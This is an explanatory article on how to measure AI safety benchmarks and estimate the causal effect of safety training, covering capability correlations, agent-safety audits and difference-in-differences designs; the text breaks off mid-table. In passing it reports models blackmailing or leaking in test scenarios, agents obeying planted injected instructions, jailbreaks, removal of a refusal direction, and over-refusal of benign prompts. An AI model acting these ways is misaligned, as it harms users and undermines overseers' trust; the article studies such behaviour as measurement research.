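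MASK is now one of six tests averaged into a "Risk Index" from 0 to 100, described in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. The other tests cover overconfidence, jailbreak resistance and other risky behaviour. Averaging may hide much of how models differ. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47 percent of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found that strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

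### Evidence from newer models

*Safetywashing* covered models up to early 2024, and later studies support its main finding for some kinds of safety test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

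One example is BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model can get this wrong through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

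Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this trade-off made refusal scores independent of general ability. But a measure can be independent of capability without being good. Scores assigned by coin flip would not correlate with capability either, and Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation does not indicate a benchmark's quality.

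Other recent results suggest that greater capability alone does little to make models safer on tests of behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its propensity for unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most prone to such actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also rated highly capable, was much less prone to them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

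### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. They asked whether one safety score can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. Their panel had up to 22 models from nine organisations, released in 2024 and 2025, and they compared four benchmarks:

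- R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparisons use the other three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This measure leaves out planning and skill with tools, which are much of what makes an agent capable.

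To see whether two tests agree for reasons other than capability, they used partial rank correlation. They ranked the models on test $x$, test $y$ and capability $z$, and fitted a line that predicts each test rank from the capability rank. What remains, the residual, is how much higher or lower a model ranks on a test than its capability predicts. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation. The textbook version, which gives nearly the same values, is

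$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If two safety tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is $(0.5-0.49)/0.51\approx0.02$. Differences in capability between models would then account for nearly all of the correlation between the tests.

One pair of tests passed this check. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test on 19 models. Resampling whole developers gives a 95 percent interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result is evidence that they measure the same behaviour, but it does not show that either measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13.

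AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model could score well by being incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the common panel and the second-lowest GPQA score. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate from another judge, the link with the jailbreak test stayed at +0.67, so failed attempts do not explain it.

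The audit is most useful as a warning about small panels. Several correlations changed greatly as Wang and colleagues added models.

| Pair of measures | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
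| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly judges harmless. In a sample of seven models, those with higher specificity appeared to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, but this trade-off disappeared with 18 models. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of them. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly about as often by chance. With 18 models, they would do so less than 4 percent of the time.

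Among older models, the more capable ones seemed more likely to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44), but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09. Among newer models the figure was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Both intervals include zero, as does the interval for the change between them, so the data do not establish that capability makes this behaviour worse or that the relation weakened in newer models. Wang and colleagues describe all these analyses as exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results.

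### What a correlation across models leaves open

Critics of the capability correlation object that it describes a set of finished models, while a developer wants to know what one training run did. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about *Safetywashing*, shash42 noted that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety. If every developer doubled its spending on safety training with each release, and this spending produced all the gains in safety, capability and safety would still rise together. The benchmark would then wrongly appear useless for crediting safety work.

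Epoch AI raises the same difficulty about capability benchmarks. Scores on many benchmarks may rise together because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers fund separate improvements in every area at once. The correlations look much the same either way, and they also depend on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks, but cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such figures because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The *Safetywashing* panel ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of its day. A strong correlation over that range may be weak evidence about two successive models from one company.

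Within single companies, the pattern can reverse. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, capability correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at +0.71 across five Anthropic models and +0.59 across eight from OpenAI, but at −0.90 across five Qwen models and −1.00 across four from Mistral. These groups are tiny, and four models would fall into perfect order, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve by chance. Still, the results give no support for applying a correlation from the whole panel to a particular company's next model.

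adamk replied that the correlations do not show a causal link and may not persist in models with new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models grow. adamk added that the method makes most sense when all the models come from one class, trained with a similar mix of techniques, or even from one family. This restriction reduces the first problem but leaves small panels, like those that produced misleading results in the audit.

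A more direct approach is to measure capability and behaviour before and after a single training run. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* for eight open models and thirteen sets of training data. The treatment was narrow training known to cause wider misbehaviour, not safety training. They compared each trained model with its own starting point on the same prompts, and reported changes in both capability and behaviour so that readers could distinguish a model that had become more harmful from one that had only become worse at answering. None of the correlation studies above followed a model through safety training in this way.

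A successful training method can also make a safety benchmark fail the independence test. Suppose a method reliably makes models more honest, and works better the more capable the model is. Once every developer adopts it, honesty will rise with capability, and an honesty benchmark that used to pass the test will fail it. adamk and colleagues, who wrote *Safetywashing*, would welcome this outcome, since they call it ideal to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. They accept that researchers must recompute the correlations as training methods change. Reports of a benchmark's capability correlation therefore need to include the date and the models used. A safety gain can also be real when the correlation is high, because a model that avoids harm through better understanding does avoid harm. Subtracting everything that moves with capability may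 therefore remove part of the training's effect.

The last objection is that a rank correlation ignores how much scores change with capability. If scores rise from 60 percent for the weakest model to 64 percent for the strongest, always in order, the correlation is 100 percent. Yet if a safety technique raises one of those models' scores by 15 points, that gain is larger than any associated with greater capability in the panel. On another benchmark, scores might range from 40 to 90 percent with a correlation of only 50 percent, and an ordinary gain in capability could easily account for 15 points. The slope, meaning the number of points a benchmark gains per unit of capability, would correctly rank the second benchmark as the greater risk for safetywashing, whereas the correlation ranks the first as riskier.

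The commenter nostalgebraist made a similar point on LessWrong, suggesting that researchers report the slope or the spread of scores directly. Adamk largely agreed. Targeted safety work will usually stand out when scores vary little among models of very different capability, but adamk warned that this doesn't always hold and that scores can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality, such as when every model passes the test. To judge the 32.5-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a reader would need to know how many points a similar rise in capability adds when safety training stays the same. A rank correlation does not give that number, and a slope fitted across finished models gives it only if their safety training did not improve along with their capability.

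## The view that a comparison group can isolate the effect

A comparison group gives a more direct estimate of what would have changed without the safety training. The researcher looks for prompts, checkpoints or models that did not receive the training but otherwise went through the same changes, and measures how much their scores moved. Economists call such a study a quasi-experiment when the treatment was not randomly assigned.

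Supporters of this approach point out that an outsider cannot retrain GPT-6 Astra with its refusal data left out. OpenAI could perhaps do so once or twice, but not for every dataset, filter and grader that changed between releases. But both have many versions, prompts and checkpoints to compare. Frauen and colleagues make a similar case for causal methods throughout model development. Developers often cannot afford to retrain a model for every candidate mixture of data, so they rely on rules of thumb, small experiments and the logs of earlier systems.

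Logs are plentiful but can be misleading. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If it sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs even when it is better. Comparing the models on equally hard queries would help, whereas collecting more logs would not. Their paper proposes a research agenda and does not test the methods. It also describes a limit of these methods, which is that two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training and different behaviour later, so an auditor who sees only a model's behaviour may be unable to tell which objective the training instilled.

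Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows that an outsider can use logs alone to estimate whether a refusal drives users away. Refusing people at random would raise ethical and practical problems, and a platform that rents a model through a fixed interface can't run such a trial at all. But a model's answers vary by chance, so large chat logs contain near-identical prompts that the same model refused one time and answered another. Kireyev compared such cases for 15 models in two public collections of conversations. The method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal reduced users' later re-engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points. The treatment was a single refusal, not safety training.

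### The regression behind the subtraction

In the earlier worked example, the estimated effect of the cyberattack training was 10 points, with fraud requests as the comparison group. A regression on the individual answers gives the same number. Let $Y$ be 100 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, so that the results come out in percentage points. Let Treated be 1 for a cyberattack request and 0 for a fraud request, and let Post be 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. Then

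$$Y = a + b\,(\text{Treated}) + c\,(\text{Post}) + d\,(\text{Treated}\times\text{Post}) + \varepsilon.$$

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Safe-response rate on fraud requests before | 72 |
| $b$ | Gap between cyberattack and fraud requests before | −2 |
| $c$ | Change on fraud requests | +8 |
| $d$ | Extra change on cyberattack requests | +10 |
| $\varepsilon$ | How far a single answer lies from its group's average | – |

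The product Treated × Post equals 1 only for cyberattack requests put to the new model, so $d$ enters only that group's average, which is $a+b+c+d$. The same requests averaged $a+b$ with the old model. The fraud requests averaged $a$ before and $a+c$ after. Subtracting the changes gives

$$\big[(a+b+c+d)-(a+b)\big]-\big[(a+c)-a\big]=(c+d)-c=d.$$

The regression can include more detail than subtraction by hand, such as a separate starting level for each prompt, so that each prompt serves as its own baseline. If a researcher gives the model each prompt several times, the answers to the same prompt will resemble one another, and the margin of error has to account for that. Treating 200 prompts with ten answers each as 2,000 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

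The potential outcomes from earlier show what $d$ measures. Write $\Delta_T(0)$ for the change that the targeted prompts would have shown without the safety training, and $\Delta_U(0)$ for the change on the untargeted prompts. If the training did not touch the untargeted prompts,

$$d=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{after}}(1)-Y_{\text{after}}(0)\mid \text{targeted}\big]}_{\text{effect on targeted prompts}}+\underbrace{\Delta_T(0)-\Delta_U(0)}_{\text{zero under parallel trends}}.$$

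The effect in this formula is an average over the targeted prompts only. A ten-point effect on cyberattack requests is not an estimate of the effect the same kind of training would have on requests about weapons or self-harm.

### Four candidate comparison groups

The algebra is the same for any comparison group, but each one requires the researcher to believe something different.

| Comparison group | What its change should capture | What the researcher must assume |
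|---|---|---|
| Untargeted prompts | A new judge, better general ability, a different style of answering | The training did not affect these prompts, and both kinds would otherwise have moved equally |
| A sibling checkpoint without safety training | All the other training since the two versions split | Both versions received the same other training |
| Other developers' models | Progress across the industry, and growing familiarity with a public test | The other developers did not change their own safety training |
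| Capability tasks | General improvement | Safety training does not affect these tasks, and general improvement moves both scores by the same number of points |

Untargeted prompts are the easiest option to use, because they require no additional model. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026), the published study closest to safety training, used this design to compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The treatment was therefore all of the tuning, including safety training. The outcome was the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt, rather than a safe-response rate.

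A tuned model normally receives prompts in a chat format that the pretrained model has never seen, so a before-and-after difference mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of formatting. The formatting alone inflated the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the change in activations by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Nakamura gave both models the same format, then subtracted the average change on 200 benign questions from the change on 200 harmful requests.

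The main direction of what remained was much closer to the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that earlier researchers had found and that, when removed, stops a model from refusing. The match rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Using the same format for both models had not improved the match, so the improvement came from the benign comparison group. However, some of the agreement is built in, because the earlier researchers found the refusal direction by subtracting a tuned model's activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, and Nakamura's estimate contains the same subtraction.

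Untargeted prompts can mislead when used as a comparison group. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Going by the majority of the five answers, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. If a researcher took refusal as the outcome and the benign prompts as the untreated group, the estimated effect on harmful prompts would be negative, even though the model refused as many of them as before. These data cannot establish whether new safety training caused the extra refusals, but if it did, the benign prompts had received the treatment too.

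A sibling checkpoint simplifies the calculation. If two versions split from one checkpoint and only one receives safety training, their scores before the split are identical, so $b$ is zero and $d$ is the gap between their scores after the training.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, using an unaligned model as the baseline to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness on harmless requests in different languages. A model may answer badly in Swahili because of its safety training or because its Swahili was always weak. If the training lowers usefulness from 80 to 76 in English and from 60 to 50 in Swahili, the finished model is 26 points worse in Swahili, but safety training accounts for only 6 of those points. The quality of the estimate depends on the unaligned model, and the earlier caution about helpful-only models applies here too.

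Anyone with paid access can use other developers' models as a comparison group. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers older and newer releases in several model families. Between releases, refusal rates fell for GPT and Claude, fell modestly for Pixtral, and rose slightly for Qwen. Claude's decline would therefore look larger than the raw change if Qwen were the comparison group, and smaller if Pixtral were. None of these families is untreated, since each developer was presumably adjusting its own safety training at the same time. The result would be the difference between two companies' programmes, estimated from very few independent models.

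Capability tasks work best as a check for other changes. Epidemiologists call an outcome that the treatment should not affect a negative control, and if it moves anyway, they suspect that something else changed. Similarly, if a release supposedly changed only a model's refusals, a jump in its mathematics score would suggest that something else changed too. Subtracting the mathematics gain from the safety gain is harder to defend, because there is little reason to expect general improvement to add the same number of points to both. *Who Pays More for Safety?* also cites earlier work on a "safety tax", a loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. If the training lowered the mathematics score by 3 points, the subtraction would wrongly add 3 points to the estimated effect on safety.

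### Related designs

Difference-in-differences requires data on at least two groups at two dates. Econometricians have developed several designs for richer data, and each could answer a different question about safety training.

**Event study: does the effect last?** A developer may want to know whether refusals learned in one stage survive later training on, say, coding. An event study estimates a separate effect for every checkpoint:

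$$Y_{it}=\alpha_t+\eta_i+\sum_{e\neq -1}\beta_e\,\mathbf{1}[t-G_i=e]+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the general level at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_i$ is the usual level of prompt $i$, and $G_i$ is the checkpoint at which safety training on that kind of prompt begins. Each $\beta_e$ is the gap between trained and untrained prompts $e$ checkpoints after training begins, relative to the gap at the last checkpoint before training. If the later values shrink, the effect is fading. The values from before training should be close to zero. If they are not, the two kinds of prompt were already diverging.

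Earlier checkpoints can also make the estimate more precise. Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie (2025), in *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators*, note that most methods either weight all periods before the treatment equally or use only the last one. They derive the weights that give the narrowest margin of error. In simulations based on US labour-survey and company data, precision often improved by more than 40 percent. The full gain requires the stronger assumption that trends were parallel before the treatment as well as after it. If a researcher assumes parallel trends only after the treatment, the last period before it is the only reliable baseline.

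In **staggered adoption**, topics enter the training at different times. Suppose a developer adds refusal training on cyberattacks in round 2 and on fraud in round 3. Nothing else changes, so both scores would have stayed at 70 percent without training.

| Prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (trained from round 2) | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Fraud (trained from round 3) | 70% | 70% | 80% |

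The true effect on cyberattack prompts is 10 points in round 2 and 20 in round 3, and the true effect on fraud prompts is 10. For many years, economists would have fitted a two-way regression with a level for each group and each round, and a single treatment effect. With these figures, that regression estimates the effect at 5 points, which is smaller than any of the true effects.

The regression does so because it averages a good comparison with a bad one. Between rounds 1 and 2, the cyberattack prompts gain 10 points relative to the untrained fraud prompts, which is the correct effect. Between rounds 2 and 3, the regression uses the cyberattack prompts as the comparison group for fraud. Both gain 10 points, so the estimated effect is zero. This estimate is wrong because the cyberattack prompts had already been treated, and they gained because the effect of their own training was still growing.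 Newer methods, including one by Callaway and Sant'Anna that many economists now use, avoid this problem by comparing each group only with groups that have not yet been treated. Chen and colleagues likewise define a separate effect for each starting date and each later period, and average them only at the end.

If the two kinds of prompt were never on parallel trends, a triple-differences design can measure the resulting bias with a second difference-in-differences, using a model that did not receive the treatment. Suppose the developer in the worked example also sells a smaller model, which received the same general updates but no cyberattack training. Its score rose by 9 points on cyberattack requests and 5 on fraud requests. Even without cyberattack training, then, the score rose 4 points more on cyberattack requests than on fraud requests. Subtracting this bias lowers the estimate for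 the larger model from 10 points to 6. This assumes that the bias is the same in both models.

The textbook chapter *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* illustrates the method with Jonathan Gruber's 1994 study of US states that required health insurance to cover maternity. Wages of married women aged 20 to 40 fell by about 3.4 percent in those states and rose by 2.8 percent elsewhere, a difference-in-differences of −6.2 percent. The same calculation gave −0.8 percent for single men of that age and workers over 40, whom the law should not have affected. Subtracting this from the first result leaves −5.4 percent but raises the standard error from 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Removing one more source of bias commonly reduces precision in this way.

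Synthetic control can be used when no single comparison group is a good match. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (Liu, 2025) uses the standard example of California, which raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack in 1989. No other state resembled California closely, so the original study compared it with a weighted average of 38 other states that tracked its cigarette sales before the tax increase. Similarly, if developer A adopted a new safety technique just before its fourth model release, it could be compared with a weighted average of other developers whose results tracked A's over the first three releases.

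| Safe-response rate | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 55% | 58% | 61% | 72% |
| Developer B | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| Developer C | 70% | 76% | 82% | 90% |

A weighted average of three parts B and one part C matches A's first three scores exactly and predicts 64.5 percent for the fourth, so the estimated effect is 7.5 points. Ordinary difference-in-differences, with B and C weighted equally, predicts 66 percent and an effect of 6 points. Liu shows that the two methods are different ways of weighting untreated units, and that no data can prove either set of weights right for the period after treatment. Liu proposes keeping every set of non-negative weights that fits the earlier trend and reporting the resulting range of effects. With three earlier releases and a few rivals, that range could be wide.

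Without a comparison group, a researcher can use an interrupted time series, which extends A's own trend. That trend of 3 points per release predicts 64 percent for the fourth release, which gives an estimated effect of 8 points. But this estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in the fourth release, so the design is best suited to closely spaced checkpoints within one training run.

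**Regression discontinuity** can be used when a cutoff decides what a model trains on. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used such a cutoff in the vocabulary of language models. Developers often build a vocabulary by ranking fragments of text and keeping, for example, the first 32,000. Fragments just inside the limit resemble those just outside, so a jump at the cutoff in how well the model predicts them can be attributed to the vocabulary. Having its own entry made a fragment up to 17 times as probable in small models and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters.

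The treatment there was a vocabulary entry, but safety data may have cutoffs too. If a developer's filter gave every prompt a harm score and sent those above 0.8 to refusal training, a researcher could compare prompts scoring 0.81 with those scoring 0.79. The estimate would hold only for prompts near the cutoff, which are likely to be borderline cases.

### Memorisation: an application with known treatment dates

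Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied difference-in-differences to pretraining, under better conditions than economists usually have. They measured how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of it. A high score alone does not show this, since some passages are easy to predict anyway.

The treatment is training on a passage at a known step $g$. The outcome is the log-probability that the model assigns to the passage at a checkpoint $c$. The comparison group is a validation set, text from the same collection that the model never trains on. If $\overline{Y}_c(g)$ is the average outcome at checkpoint $c$ for passages from step $g$, and $\overline{Y}_c(\infty)$ is the average for the validation set, the estimated effect is

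$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\overline{Y}_c(g)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\overline{Y}_c(\infty)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

The first bracket is the improvement on the trained passages since just before the model saw them. The second is the improvement on unseen text over the same steps, which reflects the model's general progress in predicting language.

The estimate depends on two assumptions, parallel trends and no anticipation. No anticipation means that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are easy to believe here because the training procedure shuffles the text, so the model sees the passages in random order.

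With passages shuffled in this way, simply comparing trained and untrained text at checkpoint $c$ would be unbiased too. The earlier checkpoint mainly adds precision. With $n$ passages in each group, outcomes of variance $\sigma^2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between a passage's scores before and after,

$$\text{variance of the simple comparison}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \text{variance of difference-in-differences}=\frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

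Difference-in-differences is more precise when the correlation $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. At 0.9, it has one fifth of the variance. A high correlation is plausible because passages that are hard to predict at one checkpoint are usually hard to predict at the next.

Lesci and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose makers published the training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. They sampled 14,300 training passages and 2,000 validation passages and scored each at 96 checkpoints, for about 1.6 million scores per model. Because there were no checkpoints within each 1,000-step window, they treated all passages in a window as if the model had seen them at the same time. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, with confidence intervals that account for the large number of estimates.

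Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect was strongest early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Lasting memorisation levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on a passage. By the end of the first pass through the data, many effects were no longer distinguishable from zero, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent passages. The pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicted that in the one with 12 billion. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers who want to use a text without the model memorising it place it early in training.

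The study covers one model family and English text, and it estimates average effects for groups of passages, not for single passages. Earlier researchers trained many models with and without a passage and averaged the results, which shows what a type of model tends to memorise, whereas Lesci and colleagues estimated what one particular model had memorised. This is another advantage over retraining, because a regulator or customer asking about the effect of safety training usually has a particular released model in mind.

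### CleanScore: an application with leaked test questions

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, studied benchmark leakage, in which a model scores well on a public test partly because it saw the questions in training. They audited existing models and deliberately leaked questions into models to see what such an audit would miss.

The audit compares each public question with two fresh versions that keep its numbers, facts and answer but change the wording. A model that has learned the published wording should do better on the original. Rewording can also make a question harder or easier, so Opoku and Banahene wrote questions that had never been public and reworded them in the same way. Leakage cannot explain a gap between the original and reworded versions of these private questions, so they serve as a negative control. The estimated advantage from leakage is the difference between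 the two gaps, $\Delta_B-b_C$, where $\Delta_B$ is the gap on the benchmark and $b_C$ is the gap on the private questions.

This subtraction assumes that rewording has the same effect on both sets. Opoku and Banahene relax the assumption by letting the two effects differ by up to a stated amount $\rho$. If the interval for $\Delta_B$ runs from $L_\Delta$ to $U_\Delta$ and the interval for $b_C$ from $L_C$ to $U_C$, the leakage advantage lies between

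$$L_\Delta-U_C-\rho\quad\text{and}\quad U_\Delta-L_C+\rho.$$

The main results use $\rho=2$ points. Readers who doubt that figure can see how the conclusion changes with a larger one, which is more informative than simply stating that parallel trends hold.

The audit tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The ten gaps between original and reworded questions ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met the rule for reporting leakage. But the rule was strict, and the private sets held only 60 mathematics and 40 science questions. In simulations with a planted advantage of 10 points, the audit reported it in only 5 percent of cases for mathematics and 11 percent for science. A small comparison group can create a false effect as well as hide a real one. One model scored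 8.8 points worse on the original private science questions than on the reworded ones, a difference compatible with chance. Subtracting that figure as if it were exact would have produced an apparent leakage advantage of 5 to 15 points.

For the deliberate leaks, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 records, which included the published wording of 100 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. They left out another 100 as the comparison group. In the first run, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic, and accuracy fell by 9 points on the questions left out but rose by 15 on the leaked ones. A before-and-after comparison of the leaked questions would have put the effect of the leak at 15 points, but difference-in-differences gives 24.

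They then trained all four models with four training seeds each.

| Model | Effect on the leaked wording | Effect on unseen rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 points | +15.4 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 |
| Average (95% interval) | +25.2 (18.0 to 32.5) | +19.2 (12.5 to 26.0) |

About three quarters of the gain (interval 50 to 113 percent) carried over to wordings the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with rewordings cannot detect this part of the gain, so Opoku and Banahene interpret the clean results of their own audit cautiously.

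In one run, OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on the questions left out fell by 34 points, so much of the estimated 46-point effect came from preventing a general decline on the leaked questions rather than from raising accuracy on them. Similarly, if other updates were eroding a model's refusals, safety training that only held them steady would have a large positive effect without raising the score.

On the science questions, leaking the text of the correct answers to StableLM-2-1.6B had an effect of 49 points on the published wording. Opoku and Banahene also ran a placebo, repeating the fine-tuning with the same number of records but no leaked questions, and the estimated effects were all within 2 points of zero. This was a single run, but it is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not produce the 49-point effect.

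### What a study of safety training would need

No published study appears to have used difference-in-differences to estimate how safety training changed a model's safe-response rate. Nakamura's work on activations comes closest. In both the memorisation and leakage studies, items received the treatment by chance. Developers, in contrast, choose safety data because it concerns harmful requests or because the model handled those requests badly, so the prompts they leave out already differ from the chosen ones before training.

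A developer could create a randomized comparison group without training a second model. With 20 categories of harmful request, it could randomly choose ten for the first round of safety training and leave the other ten for the second. The waiting categories would serve as the comparison group until the second round, and the final model would still have trained on all 20. The developer would save a checkpoint before and after each round, test every checkpoint on the same prompts, and grade all the answers with the same version of the judge. This would require some delay and extra testing.

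Randomly assigning individual prompts to the training and comparison groups would be a mistake. The memorisation study subtracted general improvement because it measured only how training on a passage affected memorisation of that passage, but safety training is supposed to generalise. If a developer trained on half of its cyberattack prompts and the model learned to refuse cyberattacks of every kind, the refusal rate might rise from 70 to 88 percent on both halves. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be zero even though the training had worked as intended. A regression discontinuity comparing prompts on either side of a harm-score cutoff would fail for the same reason.

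*CleanScore* contains a small example of such spillover. In a separate experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained a model with 360 million parameters on the published wording of half the questions in a set. Across the whole set, the model's advantage on published wording was 2.0 points larger than that of versions trained on other arithmetic problems. The advantage was no larger on the half it was trained on than on the other half (the difference was −0.5 points). A comparison between the halves would therefore have missed the effect, which appeared only in the comparison with the separately trained versions.

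Randomly assigning whole categories to the training reduces this spillover but may not remove it. If some remains, the choice of comparison group depends on the question. Untreated categories show how much more the training affected the targeted categories than the rest. A sibling checkpoint that had none of the training shows the total effect. A developer with both could estimate the spillover by comparing the untreated categories in the trained model and the sibling.

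The placebo test is easy to apply to safety training. The developer would run the same number of training steps on harmless data and check that the gap between the categories stayed near zero.

Outsiders could begin with open models. OLMo-2's pretraining and post-training data are both public, so a researcher can look up which safety prompts the model trained on. An event study would also need checkpoints saved during safety training. For a closed model, the developer would have to disclose when each round of safety training happened and what it covered, and let outside testers use the checkpoints from before and after it.

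## The view that developers should run controlled training experiments

Unlike economists studying a job-training programme, a developer can return to the point just before the treatment and train again. Because a model's weights are a file, the developer can make two identical copies of a checkpoint and give safety training to only one. If everything else about the two runs is the same, the copy without safety training supplies the missing outcome $Y(0)$. Advocates of controlled training experiments see little reason to infer that outcome from fraud prompts or rival companies' models when the developer could produce it.

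Developers can check their records to see whether two runs used the same data order, learning rate and later training, but nobody can check parallel trends for the period after the treatment. Spillover to other kinds of prompt also stops being a problem, because it is included in the measured difference between the trained model and a copy that didn't get the safety training. An experiment can also test choices the developer never made, such as adding the safety data earlier.

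### Designing the runs

The simplest design splits one checkpoint into two branches and adds safety data to one of them. The other branch needs different data in its place, or it will train for fewer steps. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave each of six branches 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from a different source, including safety text, ordinary web text and mathematics. The effect of the safety text depends on which of the other five sources it is compared with. A developer who compares a model with a version "without its safety training" therefore needs to say what that version trained on instead.

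Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The model's behaviour may change because of the refusals, the exposure to many harmful requests, or the additional training itself. A matched control, trained on the same 5,000 requests with different answers, isolates the effect of the answers.

The model itself can supply such answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied the loss of safety that often follows fine-tuning on harmless data in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained a small Llama model on human-written answers to general questions, and separately on its own answers to the same questions. Training on the human-written answers made the model far more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Training on its own answers had much less effect, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than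 from the fine-tuning process itself.

Developers usually change several ingredients at once. A factorial design trains a model for every combination of them. With safety data and new coding data as the two ingredients, four runs might give these safe-response rates:

| | Without new coding data | With new coding data |
|---|---|---|
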